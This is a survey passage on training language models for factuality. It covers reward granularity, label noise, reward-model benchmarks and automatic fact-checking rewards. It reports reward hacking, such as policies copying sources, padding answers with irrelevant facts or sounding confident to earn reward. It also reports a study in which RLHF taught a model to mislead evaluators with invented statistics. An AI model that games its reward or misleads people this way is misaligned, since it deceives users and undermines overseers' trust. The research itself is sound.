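Wen and colleagues ran a cleaner test in which all versions used the same kind of feedback. Their system splits each answer into statements and compares each one with Wikipedia. It then rewards each statement, at the token where it ends, based on whether it is true and how important it is. In the coarser versions, the system adds up these rewards and gives the total at the end of each sentence or at the end of the answer. The policy itself judges the statements, but a larger model scored the final tests.

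| When the reward arrives | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| End of the answer | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| End of each sentence | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| End of each statement | 66.8% | 68.6% |

The percentages are the average accuracy of statements across three sets of questions. Finer rewards worked better for both models, but the total gains were small, and some of Qwen's came from declining to answer more often. Qwen answered 73% of requests for biographies before training, 65% after training with one reward per answer, and 59% after training with one per statement.

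Llama's results are more encouraging on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Rewarding each statement separately increased correct statements from 4.6 to 6.2 per answer and reduced wrong ones from 2.4 to 2.1. A single reward for the whole answer reduced wrong statements further, to 1.4, but also reduced correct ones to 3.6. The policy had learned to write less, which can reduce errors even when the reward doesn't show which statements lowered the score.

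*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) makes a similar comparison with GRPO. An automatic checker labels each sentence of a model's reasoning as supported by the evidence (1), neutral (0) or contradicted (−1). One version of the training adds the average of these labels to the reward for a correct final answer. The other, FSPO, also uses the labels to adjust the credit each sentence gets. A contradicted sentence gets a negative advantage even if the answer as a whole has a positive one, and a supported sentence gets a positive advantage even if the answer's is negative.

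Throughout training, FSPO did better on a math test and on HaluEval, where the model chooses the correct answer from two options. The comparison suggests that directing credit to the right sentence helps even when the total reward already includes the same labels. But choosing between two answers is quite different from writing a long one. The rule also fails to penalize false sentences in an answer that scores exactly the group average, because every sentence in that answer gets zero credit.

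Even sentence-level rewards are too coarse for the sentence about Turing, which contains one correct year and two errors. *FARCA* (2026) assigns credit to individual facts within a sentence. It also adjusts for the checker's reliability, which it estimates by removing the most relevant sentence of evidence and measuring how much the checker's score changes.

### How much the coarseness matters

The table gives a rough estimate, based on the experiments, of what share of the gain from the finest segment scores can be achieved with one score per answer.

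| Experiment | Share of the gain with one score per answer |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, toxicity | 56% |
| Wu and colleagues, factuality (overall preference) | 48% |
| Cai and colleagues, Chinese | 60% |
| Cai and colleagues, English | 56% |
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 43% |
| Wen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% |

One score usually achieved about half of the improvement. A single score therefore makes factual training less efficient but doesn't prevent it. The loss is smaller than the ten-sentence example would have suggested, probably in part because reward and value models learn what errors look like across many answers. A holistic reward might also catch up with more training. In the toxicity experiment, both policies trained on 200,000 texts, so the result compares the rewards after equal training, not the best that each could achieve.

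Finer-grained credit has also helped in other fields. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports consistent gains over GRPO from giving more credit to the tokens that affect the final answer, but leaves open-ended text to future work. In *AnchorCredit* (2026), a model reasons about a product and then states attributes such as its weight and dimensions. The error in weight was 30.9% with GRPO and 30.8% when only the stated values were credited. It fell to 25.1% when each sentence of the reasoning was also credited for the attribute it concerned. Crediting sentences worked better than crediting tokens for weight and dimensions, which matches the result in FoRAG.

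*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) rebuilt five methods for factual training, including FactAlign, which labels both sentences and whole answers. FactAlign's published gain was 24.8 points on a measure that combines accuracy with the number of correct facts. In the 2026 study, the released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points, but the retrained version ended 2.6 points below its baseline. The retraining left out the general-purpose data from the original mixture, and the original paper had also found no gain without that data, so the sentence labels were not enough to produce the improvement.

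Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on the same 8B model. With two exceptions on long answers, none was significantly better than the untrained model on any of four tests. They trained small adapters instead of the whole model, and gave at least one method far less training than in its original paper, so the methods might do better at full scale. But they found that what a reward measures matters more than the choice of training algorithm, and several of the rewards favoured length, format or brevity over facts, which more precise credit assignment can't correct.

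### What finer scores cost

Finer-grained rewards take a modest amount of extra computing. FoRAG's training took 33 hours with holistic rewards, 50 with sentence rewards and 56 with subclaim rewards. Producing ten times as many answers with a holistic reward would have taken over 300 hours. Cai and colleagues scored one sentence at a time, and they expect almost no extra computing if the reward model scores every sentence in one pass. Wu and colleagues' reward models did this and added about 1% to training time.

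A harder problem is that separate rewards can pull against each other. Wu and colleagues varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two fixed:

| Weight on relevance | Factuality score | Relevance score | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.760 | 0.637 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.816 | 0.513 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.860 | 0.425 | 0.241 | 110 |

With the highest weight on relevance, the fine-grained policy scored lower on factuality than the policy trained on overall preferences, which scored 0.781. This choice of weight affected factuality more than the choice between fine-grained feedback and overall preferences did. When the researchers removed the factuality reward, the policy answered questions without using the passages and often hallucinated.

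The policy can also raise its factuality score by copying from the passages. Asked when the French joined the American Revolution, the policies at all three settings began with the same sentences from the first passage, almost word for word. Those with a lower weight on relevance then added more. Without any relevance reward, average length rose to 179 as the policy copied large parts of the passages. Copied text is faithful, so it deserves a high factuality score, but a user who wanted a short explanation gets an extract. The factuality model also made many of its mistakes on sentences that rephrased the passages, so copying is a safer way for the policy to earn the reward.

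A sentence's score depends on how its subclaims are combined. One of the examples in FoRAG's instructions is a sentence about a "successful producer and engineer" who has worked with Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift. Three of its ten subclaims are only that Nelson is an artist, that McGraw is an artist and that Swift is an artist. If the producer had never worked with any of them, the three subclaims that he had would be false. The sentence would then score 0.7 with the average, 0 with the minimum and 1 with the maximum.

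The maximum is unsuitable because one true detail is enough for a high score, however many false ones accompany it. Under the minimum, a sentence with one small error scores like one that is entirely invented. The average distinguishes between them, but a policy can raise it by adding trivial facts. Cai and colleagues allow all three, and their use of a loss function for continuous scores suggests they chose the average.

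The same difficulty arises when a developer combines claims into one score for the answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses a reward whose first term is *F*/(*T* + 1), where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* here is the total number of claims. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 earns 0.73, and one with 16 out of 20 earns 0.76, although it has twice as many errors. Further terms reward detail and relevance. When Amatya and colleagues trained a model with this kind of reward, 36% of its biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the request.

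## How label errors reach the reward model and the policy

Labelling mistakes can affect the policy only by changing the reward model's scores. How much they change the scores depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern.

### Random mistakes shrink the gaps between scores

Suppose careful annotators would choose answer A over answer B with probability *p*, and random mistakes reverse a fraction *e* of the recorded choices. A wins a recorded comparison when an annotator prefers A and makes no mistake, or prefers B and makes one:

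$$\tilde{p} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.2, A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, a win probability of *p* corresponds to a score gap of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the gap between A and B falls from about 2.2 to 1.05. The table shows the effect of the same 20% error rate on other pairs.

| True preference for A | True score gap | Recorded preference | Learned score gap |
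|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

A keeps the higher score in every row, and would at any error rate below 50%, but large gaps shrink the most. Even if all careful annotators agreed, A would win only 80% of the recorded comparisons, so the learned gap could not exceed 1.39. The reward model therefore penalizes a blatant fabrication only slightly more than a doubtful claim.

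Smaller gaps change the policy less, because the reward is weighed against the penalty for drift. At the optimum, the policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). With β = 1, the true gap would multiply those odds by 9, while the learned gap multiplies them by 2.8. A developer can compensate by halving β, which raises the learned gap's factor to about 8. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so noise that shrinks all the gaps by the same factor doesn't affect the advantages.

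Random labeling errors mainly increase the amount of data a developer needs. When 20% of the labels are wrong, a developer needs about six times as many comparisons to estimate a true preference of 90% with the same precision.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Suppose instead that annotators miss 90% of unsupported claims when the wording is confident and 40% when it is cautious, and never object to a supported claim. These miss rates are close to those implied by Hosking and colleagues' comparison of crowdworkers with researchers. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly will learn these scores:

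| | Cautious wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported claim** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Unsupported claim** | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The policy can gain 0.5 in reward by stating an unsupported claim more confidently, but only another 0.1 by then replacing that claim with a supported one. A policy that can't find the right fact can therefore still get most of the reward through confident wording.

The result is worse if the reward model can't distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. Suppose 20% of confident claims and 10% of cautious ones are unsupported, but annotators label 98% of the confident claims and 94% of the cautious ones as supported. The reward model then learns to score confident claims higher, even though they are unsupported twice as often.

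Collecting ten times as many labels from the same annotators would give more precise estimates of these numbers but would not correct them. Chance might hide the difference between 98% and 94% with 100 labels of each kind, but the reward model will almost certainly learn it from 10,000 of each.

The TRIVIA+ experiment doesn't rule this out. Patterned noise did no more damage than random noise in that experiment, but nobody trained a policy against the detectors.

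### When most of the flagged sentences are correct

Even a fairly accurate checker can be wrong about half of the sentences it flags. Suppose 10% of sentences are unsupported, and the checker catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. In 1,000 sentences:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsupported** | 80 | 20 |
| **Supported** | 90 | 810 |

Only 80 of the 170 flagged sentences, or 47%, are unsupported. The checker labels 89% of all sentences correctly, but a checker that never flagged anything would label 90% correctly.

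Noisy faithfulness labels can still be useful for training. Suppose 10% of supported sentences and 80% of unsupported ones are flagged. If each sentence gets a reward of −1 when flagged and +1 otherwise, supported sentences average 0.8 and unsupported ones average −0.6. The policy gets more reward by writing supported sentences, as long as the false alarms don't fall mostly on one kind of sentence, such as paraphrases.

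False alarms make up a larger share of flagged sentences as the policy improves. If training reduces unsupported sentences to 2% and the checker's error rates stay the same, only 14% of flagged sentences will be unsupported.

### An experiment with corrupted preferences

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied how firmly annotators hold their preferences and how wrong labels affect a reward model. In the first experiment, 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page asking for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

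Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the same person praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it says Lucifer is a planet.

An ordinary annotation platform would have recorded the participants' original choices, so the 91% doesn't estimate how many preference labels are wrong. Some participants may also have written their explanations from memory without rereading the page. The explanation matched the originally chosen answer in 34.5% of the swaps and the substituted answer in 21%. Most of the other explanations were too vague to match either. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%, which is better evidence that the labels are noisy.

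For the second experiment, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 preference pairs, after reversing some of the labels at random. The margin, which is the average score gap between the preferred and rejected answers, halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters. For Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion, it took 32.6%. Accuracy on the test pairs changed much less:

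| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs whose order changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 | — |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The formula for random mistakes predicts much of this. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay the same while the gaps between scores shrink. For pairs with a true preference of 90%, the formula predicts that the gap halves when 19% of labels are reversed, which is close to the result for DeBERTa. Gemma's gap shrank less than the formula predicts, perhaps because one pass through the data wasn't enough for its scores to reach the predicted values.

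The noise also changed how the reward model ranked answers in ways the formula doesn't predict. With 30% of labels reversed, the order changed in a fifth of the test pairs, although many of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. The correlation between an answer's score and its length rose to 0.29, from 0.16 with the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the labels contained no information about preferences, yet longer answers still tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.39). Random mistakes can therefore create a systematic bias in a reward model with limited data, because simple features such as length have more influence when the real signal is weak.

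These percentages don't include mistakes already in the data. HH-RLHF's researchers agreed with its annotators on only about 63% of pairs.

### Mistakes on close pairs

Which labels are wrong also matters. In two further tests, Wu reversed 30% of the labels. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, but reversing those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. For DeBERTa, the order changed in 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second.

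This test is harsh because annotators who couldn't decide between two similar answers would probably guess, which would reverse about half of the close pairs instead of all of them.

The finding could matter for factuality, because two answers that differ only in one date are a close pair for an annotator who doesn't check the date. Mistakes would then be concentrated in the pairs from which the reward model learns most about facts. This is an inference, since HH-RLHF contains general conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and nobody in the study compared answers with source documents.

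Wu also used the corrupted reward models to choose answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model generated 64 answers, each reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored that selection. Selecting with this uncorrupted model raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and disappeared when half the labels were reversed. Yet the score each corrupted model gave its own selections rose with the number of answers available, so a developer tracking only that score would have seen steady improvement.

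The experiment measures agreement with the uncorrupted reward model, which may have faults of its own. It also involves no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what would happen to a policy trained on the corrupted scores.

Labelling mistakes on this scale have occurred. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people discovered only by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Statistical tests can detect even 10% corruption, but they require either several trained models or a reference set known to be clean. A developer could get such a set by having experts carefully label a small number of pairs.

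### Can RLHF make false answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when the reward only partly tracks correctness. In their main task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO against two reward models, one based on general chatbot preferences and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. In a second task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward when they passed the two easiest tests.

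People then judged the results. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which would take around 15 minutes to read in full. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The false positive rate in the table is how often people accepted a wrong answer on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
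|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the answers were barely more accurate. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

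The researchers also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose much less. This suggests that faults in the original rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### What the missing story changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the Evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" Valid?*, examined the code and found that in the reading experiment, the reward models received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The policy received only the beginning of the story. According to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

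A policy in this position can only guess the answer, and the reward model can only score how good the argument sounds. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the original training, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, had the policy reason before choosing, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

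In another run, they kept the newer model and prompts but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the story was necessary for the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, didn't return. The researchers attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but this run suggests the older model or the prompts also contributed.

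Their replication has other limits:

- It covers only one of the three combinations of task and reward, the reading task with general preferences.
- It has no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether the repaired model's wrong answers were more or less convincing.
- It restored the story to the policy and the reward model together, so it can't show how much each contributed.
- For programming, the researchers found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, but they didn't repeat the training.

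Wen, Zhong and colleagues replied that they had deliberately built the flaws into the reward models to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They said they had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They also defended the shortened texts, saying that these are common in popular training software because many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

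The reply is reasonable for the reward model, because annotators in a hurry do judge arguments without reading the source. An appendix table in the original paper also lists the reward model's inputs without the story, although Chandna, Fluri and Carroll write that the paper never mentions the omission. But the original paper presents its training as standard practice, and a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide most of the text from the policy. The experiment shows that RLHF can teach a model to argue persuasively when neither the policy nor the reward model can check the facts, but it is much weaker evidence that this happens when they can.

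### Giving the reward model the source

If a faithfulness reward model doesn't receive the retrieved context *z*, the best score it can learn for an answer is an average over all the contexts in which that answer might appear:

$$\hat{R}(x,y) = P(\text{supported} \mid x, y)$$

A reward model without the retrieved page in its input gives the sentence "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" the same score whether the page gives the year as 2019 or 2016. It can still learn that some kinds of statement are usually supported, so the policy will learn to produce them. More careful labeling can't solve this, because the correct label depends on the missing page.

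The context, including the passage that decides the question, also has to fit within the reward model's input limit. A developer can check whether the reward model uses the context by pairing supported answers with unrelated passages. If the scores barely fall, they are based on the answers' wording.

General reward models often misjudge answers based on retrieved documents. *RAG-RewardBench*, a benchmark from December 2024, contains 1,485 preference pairs for retrieval-augmented generation. Some test whether a model cites the right passage, and others whether it declines to answer when the documents are insufficient or handles documents that conflict. *RAG-RewardBench* tested 45 reward models and described building one tailored to this setting as an open challenge. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by turning question-answering datasets into preference pairs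 that prioritize support from the documents over style.

A reward that has access to sources can still measure something other than factuality. The factuality rewards that Amatya and colleagues compared often disagreed with one another and with standard tests. KnowRL, for example, looks up Wikipedia pages by title, so the factual part of its reward provided no useful signal for open-ended questions, which don't come with a title. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME.

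### How accurate current reward models are

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a public test of whether reward models can recognize factual errors. Its factuality section has 475 prompts from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. The reward model has to give the accurate answer the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Some of the inaccurate answers come from models instructed to make subtle mistakes.

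*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested some of the same models on pairs of research reports, most of them 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The table compares the results. A "trained scorer" outputs only a number, and a "prompted model" is an LLM judge.

| Model | Type | Factuality, one of four (chance 25%) | Long reports, one of two (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
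| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Trained scorer | 84.6% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | Trained scorer | 81.3% | 66.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | Trained scorer | 76.2% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted model | 67.4% | 81.9% |

The best factuality score in the original 2025 results was 87.2%, from LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5%. Picking the right answer from four 85% of the time corresponds to about 95% accuracy on a single pair, if the three comparisons are independent. By this measure, good reward models make fewer mistakes than many annotators.

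But this section of the test concerns truth, and its prompts come from ordinary chats instead of questions with retrieved documents. Two language models labeled the answers, and Malik and colleagues kept only the answers on which both models agreed. That probably removed many of the ambiguous cases, but the answer key is still wrong wherever both models missed an error.

The trained scorers did much worse on long reports, even with only two to choose from. The reports in each pair differ in length by at most 10%, so a scorer can't rely much on a preference for longer text. However, Liu and colleagues labelled the reports for overall quality, including insight and readability, so poor performance doesn't prove that a scorer misses factual errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced many of the initial labels, which may have favoured Gemini 2.5 Flash.

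Judging instructions can substantially raise the scores of prompted models. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 69.1% on the factuality section on its own and 84.4% with instructions that a language model had written after studying 100 examples. The much smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 52.2% to 64.3%. Several models trained specifically to judge answers scored only 36% to 55%. The examples came from the same section, so some of the gain may come from learning how this test defines an error.

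Instructions written for one quality can make a judge less accurate on another. Using instructions developed for the section on staying on topic lowered factuality accuracy by 21 points. A judge that is good at recognizing relevant answers may therefore be worse at recognizing true ones, which is another reason to label and score relevance and factuality separately.

A reward model's high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee a better policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and their average results on other tasks. Of the benchmark's six sections, factuality had the strongest correlation, but the correlation was weaker for PopQA, a set of short factual questions. When reward models were used in PPO training, their benchmark scores were useful for identifying the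 poor ones but not for ranking the better ones. Reward models with overall scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they were built from a different starting model than the policy. A developer who wants a more factual policy therefore has to test the policy's answers as well as the reward model.

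## Replacing human labels with automatic checks

Language models can now do most of the comparison between an answer and its sources. Developers either turn the resulting verdicts into preference pairs or use them directly as a reward for the policy. Using them directly requires neither human labels nor a learned reward model.

### From an answer to a reward

An automatic check usually has four steps:

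1. *Extract subclaims.* A language model rewrites the answer as short statements that make sense on their own. The earlier sentence about Alan Turing would become three: Turing was born in 1911, died in 1954, and died in New York.
2. *Retrieve evidence.* The system searches Wikipedia, the web or a stored set of pages for each subclaim. In question answering from documents, the evidence is already in the prompt, so the system only has to find the right passage.
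3. *Judge each subclaim.* A model compares the subclaim with the evidence and labels it as supported or unsupported. Only the year of Turing's death passes.
4. *Combine the verdicts.* The sentence earns 1/3 if the reward is the fraction of supported claims, and 0 if a single error is enough to fail.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) applied these steps to biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence. If Wikipedia supports *F* of an answer's *T* claims, the answer's score is *F*/*T*. A model's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it answers.

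People first checked the biographies by hand, at a cost of $4 each. Two annotators gave the same label to 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which model wrote them. The automatic version estimated a model's overall score with an error of less than 2%. Min and colleagues used it on 6,500 biographies from 13 models, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

The 2% refers to a model's average score, in which opposite mistakes cancel out. Suppose Wikipedia supports 600 of 1,000 facts. A checker that wrongly rejects 100 of the supported facts and wrongly accepts 100 of the unsupported ones will still report the right score, 60%, although a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. These errors matter little for a benchmark that compares models, but a training reward depends on the verdicts for individual answers.

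SAFE followed in 2024, replacing Wikipedia with Google Search and adding two steps, one to rewrite vague claims and one to discard irrelevant ones. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, report that SAFE took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4, and that the fixed instructions for the two added steps alone cost about $1.70. At that rate, those instructions cost about 60 cents for a biography of 35 facts.

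Song and colleagues also found that SAFE extracts too many claims. It turned one remark about a museum into four: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best such museums, and it is one of the best in the world. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, then judges each one against up to ten search results. Annotators preferred its lists of claims over those from SAFE 93% of the time.

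VeriScore also takes account of how much an answer covers. *K* is the number of supported claims expected in a good answer, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims that models make in that field:

$$P = \frac{F}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{F}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

If *K* is 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, scores 0.40, while an answer with 24 claims, 18 of them supported, scores 0.82.

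VeriScore has become a common basis for training rewards. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the original FActScore. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, from Meta, ran VeriScore's steps in parallel and cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

This speed makes it practical to check answers at the scale of a training run. Meta's run used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, or 16,000 answers. Having people check them at $4 each would have cost $64,000. Professional fact-checkers needed nine minutes per biography for FActScore. At that rate, the work would have taken 2,400 hours, and training would have had to pause for each batch of labels. Automatic checking also costs money, since Meta used 32 high-end graphics processors for it, but the same processors can be used for the next run.

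### Preference pairs without human labels

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used automatic checks to build preference pairs. They had a 7B Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people, scored every biography with FActScore, and paired the biographies of the same person, marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Each person's ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people yield up to 13,320. They did the same with answers to medical questions, then trained the models with DPO.

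A second version used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one, on the theory that a model answers more consistently when it has learned the fact.

The table compares the results for Llama 2 7B with Meta's chat version of the same model, which had ordinary RLHF training.

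| Training | Biographies: correct / incorrect facts | Share correct | Medical answers: correct / incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Ordinary RLHF (Llama 2 Chat) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Pairs from FActScore | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Pairs from the model's own consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

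Training on the FActScore pairs reduced the error rate by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical answers, compared with Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with ordinary RLHF. This comparison favours the new method because Llama 2 Chat is a general assistant, while Tian and colleagues trained their models on the two kinds of question in the test. When they trained Llama 2 Chat itself on the FActScore pairs, its accuracy rose from 74.8% to 83.1% for biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% for medical answers. These gains are smaller, but they show that factuality training can still improve accuracy after RLHF.

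*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* addresses faithfulness more directly, because it checks summaries against their source. It scores pairs of similar summaries with two cheap automatic metrics and keeps only the pairs where both metrics give the same summary the higher score. The table shows the results on summaries of Reddit posts, measured with AlignScore, a metric not used in training.

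| Model | Before preference training | Ordinary RLHF | Pairs from two metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

Ordinary RLHF made all three models less faithful, yet ChatGPT rated the RLHF summaries better overall about 60% of the time, partly because they contained more detail. The same conflict between overall preference and truth appeared with human raters, and replacing them with a model doesn't resolve it unless the model checks facts separately.

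### A reward for precision, and what it leaves open

Preference pairs come from a fixed set of answers, so they become outdated as the policy changes. Checking the policy's new answers during training avoids this, but it also gives the policy many more chances to exploit the checker. The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* tries to close the obvious loopholes:

$$\frac{F}{T+1} \;+\; \lambda \log(1+F) \;+\; \mu\,\mathbf{1}(y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

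The fraction measures precision, and the logarithm rewards detail. The last term adds μ if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model. Meta's researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and tested different weights on six sets of factual questions:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the starting model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | — |
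| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The researchers warn that a policy can raise its precision by writing very short answers. In this experiment, however, answers became more detailed even when the reward measured only precision. This may be partly because the reward adds 1 to the denominator, so an answer with a single correct claim scores 0.5, while one with ten correct claims and no false ones scores 0.91.

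The policy instead learned to give less relevant answers. When the researchers asked an early version who Leon Wildes is, it identified Wildes as an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A reward for detail encouraged this, since general facts are a safe way to increase *F*. When the reward included precision and detail but not relevance, both factual measures were at or near their best, but the judge preferred the answers only 36.9% of the time. The researchers' main model was trained with the relevance term and without the reward for detail.

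### One point for an answer without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward, which they call binary retrieval-augmented reward. If $C(x,y)$ stands for the passages that a search finds for question *x* and answer *y*, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if nothing in } C(x,y) \text{ contradicts } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

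The researchers saved up to ten web pages for each training question. For each answer, the system picked the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B compared them with the whole answer at once instead of extracting claims. This was two to four times as fast as VeriScore. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
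|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Overall quality, rated by a model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

AlpacaEval tests general requests, so the last column shows whether factual training made the model less useful. The binary reward barely changed the AlpacaEval score, while the VeriScore reward lowered it by 12.5 points. But the paper describes its VeriScore reward without a relevance term, and the quality of Meta's answers also fell without one. The table may therefore compare the binary reward with a weaker version of the VeriScore reward.

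In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy had mostly learned to omit claims it would have gotten wrong. On the short questions in PopQA, it learned to answer "I don't know" 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

The penalty for drift explains why the policy doesn't decline every question, even though "I don't know" earns the same reward as a correct answer. By the earlier formula, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of one answer against another by exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference in their rewards. With a small β, wrong answers almost disappear, but correct answers and refusals keep the same ratio as in the starting model. The policy therefore declines most often on questions the starting model rarely answers correctly. If the starting model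 answers a question correctly 30% of the time, declines 5% of the time and is otherwise wrong, the ideal policy would answer correctly 86% of the time and decline 14% of the time. If the starting model is right only 1% of the time and still declines 5% of the time, the ideal policy would decline 83% of the time.

The same formula shows why the reward favours short answers. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims is 2.2 times as likely to be free of errors as one with 20. At a 30% error rate, the shorter answer is about 210 times as likely to be error-free. Real training stops well before the ideal policy, so the penalty strength β also affects how far training moves the policy. One of Chen, Asai and colleagues' runs produced brief, uninformative answers with β = 0.001, but answers stayed informative with β = 0.003.

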